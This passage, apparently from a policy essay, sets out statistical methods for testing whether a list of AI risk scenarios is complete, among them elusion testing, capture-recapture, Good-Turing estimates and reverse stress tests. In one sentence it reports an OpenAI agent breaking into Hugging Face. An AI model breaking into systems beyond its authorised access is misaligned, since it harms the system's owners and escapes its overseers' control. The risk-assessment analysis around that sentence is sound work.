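An auditor can start immediately if there is a record of the discarded scenarios. SaferAI, for example, cut 560 combinations of attacker, target and method to nine. An auditor could draw 30 of the other 551 at random, build a rough model of each, and check whether any exceeds a threshold, such as $1bn of expected damage a year.

Suppose an auditor models 30 of the 551 combinations, chosen at random, and none exceeds the threshold. At 95% confidence, as many as 50 of the 551, or about 9%, could still exceed it, because a random draw of 30 would miss all 50 slightly more than one time in 20. To lower that limit to five, the auditor would have to model 216 combinations. To be 95% sure that none exceeds the threshold, the auditor would have to model 524, and modeling all 551 would take little more work.

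Lawyers use the same procedure, which they call elusion testing, to check whether a keyword search has missed relevant documents. Favro's *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* describes a 2023 patent case in which one company drew 2,397 documents at random from the roughly 590,000 it had not handed over, and found two relevant ones. Its opponent then proposed one more search term, which found another 28 documents. All 28 were relevant, and none were in the sample.

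A random sample of that size had only about a one-in-nine chance of including any of the 28, so their absence is not surprising, though Favro thought it cast doubt on the sample. Two in 2,397 is a tiny rate, but across 590,000 documents it implies about 500 missed ones. A search by someone who knew what to look for was better at finding missed documents, while random sampling was better for estimating how many there were. An auditor of AI scenarios should do both and report the results separately, since the 9% figure holds only for random draws.

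An audit of this kind can only find scenarios that are among the 560. All of SaferAI's combinations have a human attacker, so no sample of them would have included the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face. The audit also counts every combination equally, even though one of the 50 it might miss could do more damage than the other 49 together.

### Give two teams the same task

Two teams can provide some evidence about scenarios that nobody has written down. Each team draws up a list without seeing the other's, and a third party matches the entries. Suppose one team lists 40 scenarios and the other 30, with 20 in common. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of everything there was to find, the total is 60. The general formula is

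estimated total = (first list × second list) / entries in common.

The teams named 50 different scenarios between them, so an estimated 10 are on neither list.

Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They tag the ones they catch, release them, and see how many tagged animals turn up in the next catch. Software engineers use it to estimate how many defects two inspectors both missed, which helps them decide whether to inspect again (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999, *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*).

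Caseley and colleagues applied it to two companies competing to supply the same equipment to the UK's Ministry of Defence.

| Stage of the assessment | First company | Second company | In common | Named by either | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 84 |
| Midpoint, without optional features that the customer later dropped | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 68 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |

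At the midpoint, about 20 hazards seemed to be missing from both lists. Each company had also left out simple hazards, such as excessive vibration in one case and poor ventilation in the other. By the end, the companies had found nearly all the hazards between them, according to the estimate.

Some of that improvement may come from how the auditors matched the companies' lists. Where one company listed stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate manuals, the other listed only "human error", and an auditor had to decide whether they were the same. Different auditors made the two comparisons, so the second may have been more willing to count items as matches.

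Analysts who list the same hazards can still disagree about the risk. The companies gave the same severity rating to only 23 of the 35 hazards they shared, and for two hazards, one company chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) found a much bigger gap when seven European teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. All seven identified the most important hazardous events. But of the six that estimated frequencies, one expected an accident with the arm that unloads ammonia trucks about once in 270 years, and another about once in 6.7 million years.

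The formula assumes that the teams work independently and, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes, that every item is equally easy to find. If some scenarios are obvious, both teams will list them, so the overlap will be large and the estimate too low. In the example with 40 and 30 entries, there might be another 100 scenarios that neither team could imagine, and the formula would still give 60.

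The Process Improvement Institute, a safety consultancy, reports trials in which each of two expert teams missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. If the teams' mistakes were independent, both would have missed only about one major scenario in 400. But the consultancy chose teams with equivalent expertise, and people with the same expertise tend to miss the same things. Experts on AI risk probably overlap even more in what they miss, because they read each other's lists. A regulator should recruit teams from different fields and treat the estimate of how many scenarios both teams missed as a minimum.

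### Count the types that have appeared once

An agency with a good record of incidents can estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new type. Suppose it has recorded 200 incidents, and 12 of them are the only one of their type. The *Good-Turing estimate* of that chance is 12/200, or 6%, because if the agency removed one incident at random, its type would be missing from the rest of the record in 12 cases out of 200. If the scenario list includes every type seen so far, the chance that the next incident will fall outside it is about 6% or less.

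Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* to decide when a developer has tested an AI agent enough. A developer who recalculates after every test and stops as soon as the number looks good will sometimes stop because of luck. To avoid this, Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it.

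Researchers tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which they had identified 538 types of failure. At the start, a session had about a 15% chance of revealing a new type. It took about 3,000 sessions on average to establish, at 95% confidence, that the chance had fallen below 10%. Much lower limits are harder to establish. Showing that the chance is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 sessions in a row without a new type of failure, even with a fixed number of tests and no repeated checking.

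None of this measures how severe the new types will be. Suppose that incidents of known types cost $1 million on average. If new types cost the same, they account for 6% of the expected loss from the next incident, but if they cost $100 million on average, they account for 86%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for the cost of failures, and that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

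The estimate also depends on how a type is defined. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) used data from body-worn motion sensors to measure something similar, the share of situations for which a machine-learning system has too few examples. When they split 14 activities into 44 narrower situations and then into 78, by sensor angle and movement intensity, the share rose even though the data had not changed.

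Pal and colleagues propose a version that weights each situation by its consequences. This helps with rare situations that somebody has described, but nobody can weight a type of harm that nobody has thought of. All of these estimates also assume that future incidents will resemble past ones, or differ from them in a known way. The release of a much more capable AI model could make a 6% estimate obsolete within a week.

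### Swap each scenario for another of its class

A list can include every important class and still mislead if its scenarios are atypical. To check for this, someone who did not write the list replaces one scenario with another from the same class, keeps the class's frequency the same, and repeats the calculation. If the decision changes, the original scenario did not represent its class for that purpose.

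For example, suppose an insurer has $500 million of capital, and a week-long failure of an AI provider would cost it $200 million. The insurer would survive. If the tester substitutes a three-week failure that costs $600 million, the insurer is ruined, so the class "AI provider fails" is too broad for a survival test. The insurer can split the class into short and long failures, or represent it by the worst failure it considers plausible.

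Random swaps often miss rare, extreme members of a class. In the class with nine $1bn variants and one $91bn variant, if the list uses a $1bn variant, a random swap has a one in nine chance of drawing the $91bn one, and three different swaps have a one in three chance. For a survival test, it is better to look for the most damaging substitute that is about as plausible as the original.

Breuer and colleagues use a computer search to do this for a bank's loans. Lloyd's is making a broader substitution in 2026 by running its old and new cyber scenarios side by side.

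Testers can only substitute scenarios that they think of as belonging to the class. If they all picture the failure of an AI provider as an outage, none of them will substitute a provider that keeps running but gives subtly wrong answers for a month.

### Work back from an intolerable loss

In a reverse stress test, the agency names a loss it could not accept, such as $50bn in one year, and asks people who have not seen the list to find ways that loss could occur. It then checks whether each of these ways belongs to a listed class.

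Safety engineers routinely search backwards like this. Some of the teams in the ammonia study started with a major accident and worked back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Others started with single faults and worked forwards, or went through the plant area by area with checklists. Lauridsen and colleagues report that the teams combined these approaches. A regulator should probably combine them too, because someone who starts from a $50bn loss may not think of a small fault that spreads.

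The test can expose a serious omission within an afternoon. Anyone who asked how AI could contribute to $50bn of damage to computer systems would soon think of criminals directing an AI model. The definition of catastrophic risk in California and New York leaves out this scenario.

Failure to find a new route proves much less, since the searchers are limited by their imagination. Success can also mislead, because determined people can always invent a far-fetched disaster. The agency should therefore set a minimum frequency beforehand, such as once in 1,000 years, and have people who took no part in the search judge whether each route meets it. They will often disagree about such low frequencies, as the ammonia teams did. The number of routes does not show how likely the loss is, because one route could be more likely than 20 others combined.

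### Compare the list with thousands of generated scenarios

AI models can write far more scenarios than any panel of experts. An agency could ask several models for a few thousand scenarios, varying the technology, country and kind of victim in each request. It could then group similar scenarios automatically and have people read one from each group the list doesn't cover. Li and colleagues used a similar method to sort the failures of coding agents. They had a model describe each failure, then clustered the descriptions.

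The agency could also make a Good-Turing estimate for the generated set. If only 1% of 5,000 scenarios were the sole example of their type, the models would rarely produce a new type if they kept writing. But this wouldn't show how many types of harm the models would never write about. The size of a group also means little, since a model might write hundreds of stories about rogue AI because people have published so many.

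Generated scenarios are most useful if the models have different blind spots from the experts and from each other. The closest evidence is discouraging, though it concerns risk estimates rather than scenario writing. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI's researchers suggest that their simulated experts may have agreed partly because they were less diverse than human experts. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five language models with senior and specialist cybersecurity experts on 18 questions about standard scenarios. The models' average ratings were consistently lower than the experts'. The experts may have been too pessimistic, but if the models were wrong, an agency could not remove an error that all five share by pooling their answers.

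An agency can directly measure some of what the models miss. It could take models whose training data ends before a known set of incidents, have them write scenarios without internet access, and count how many of the incidents the scenarios cover. If the models missed a third of the incidents, their failure to find a gap in the agency's list would be weak evidence that the list has none.

### An order for a regulator

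Some of these tests take days and others take years. A regulator should start with the quick ones that can rule out a list, and should not show testers the list until they have thought about the possible harms themselves.

1. Write down the decision, the threshold that would change it, the boundaries of the classes and the lowest frequency that counts as plausible. Then freeze the list.
2. Ask two independent teams to draw up their own lists and to work back from an intolerable loss. Compare the results with the frozen list and estimate how many scenarios both teams missed.
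3. Generate a large set of scenarios with AI and have people review those that fall outside the list.
4. Swap each listed scenario for others in its class.
5. Audit the discarded scenarios, both at random and by choosing the ones that look most dangerous. Authors who kept no record of what they discarded should have to reconstruct one.
6. Once a year, classify the new incidents and near misses, and update the Good-Turing estimate.

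The regulator should reject the list if any step produces even one plausible scenario that the list does not represent and that would change the decision. The number of omissions matters much less, because a list could omit 20 scenarios like event A and still give the right answer for the insurer with $150bn of capital.

The list's writers can add the missing scenario and resubmit the list for testing, but new testers should examine it. The original testers have already found what they could, so their finding no further gaps would be weak evidence that the list is representative.

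If the decision depends on total risk, the regulator needs a stricter rule, because a list can be unrepresentative even when the testers find nothing. After the random audit of 30 combinations, as many as 50 others could still each cause more than $1bn of expected damage a year, or more than $50bn together. If an extra $50bn a year would change the decision, the regulator should reject the list until a larger audit rules out that much missed damage.
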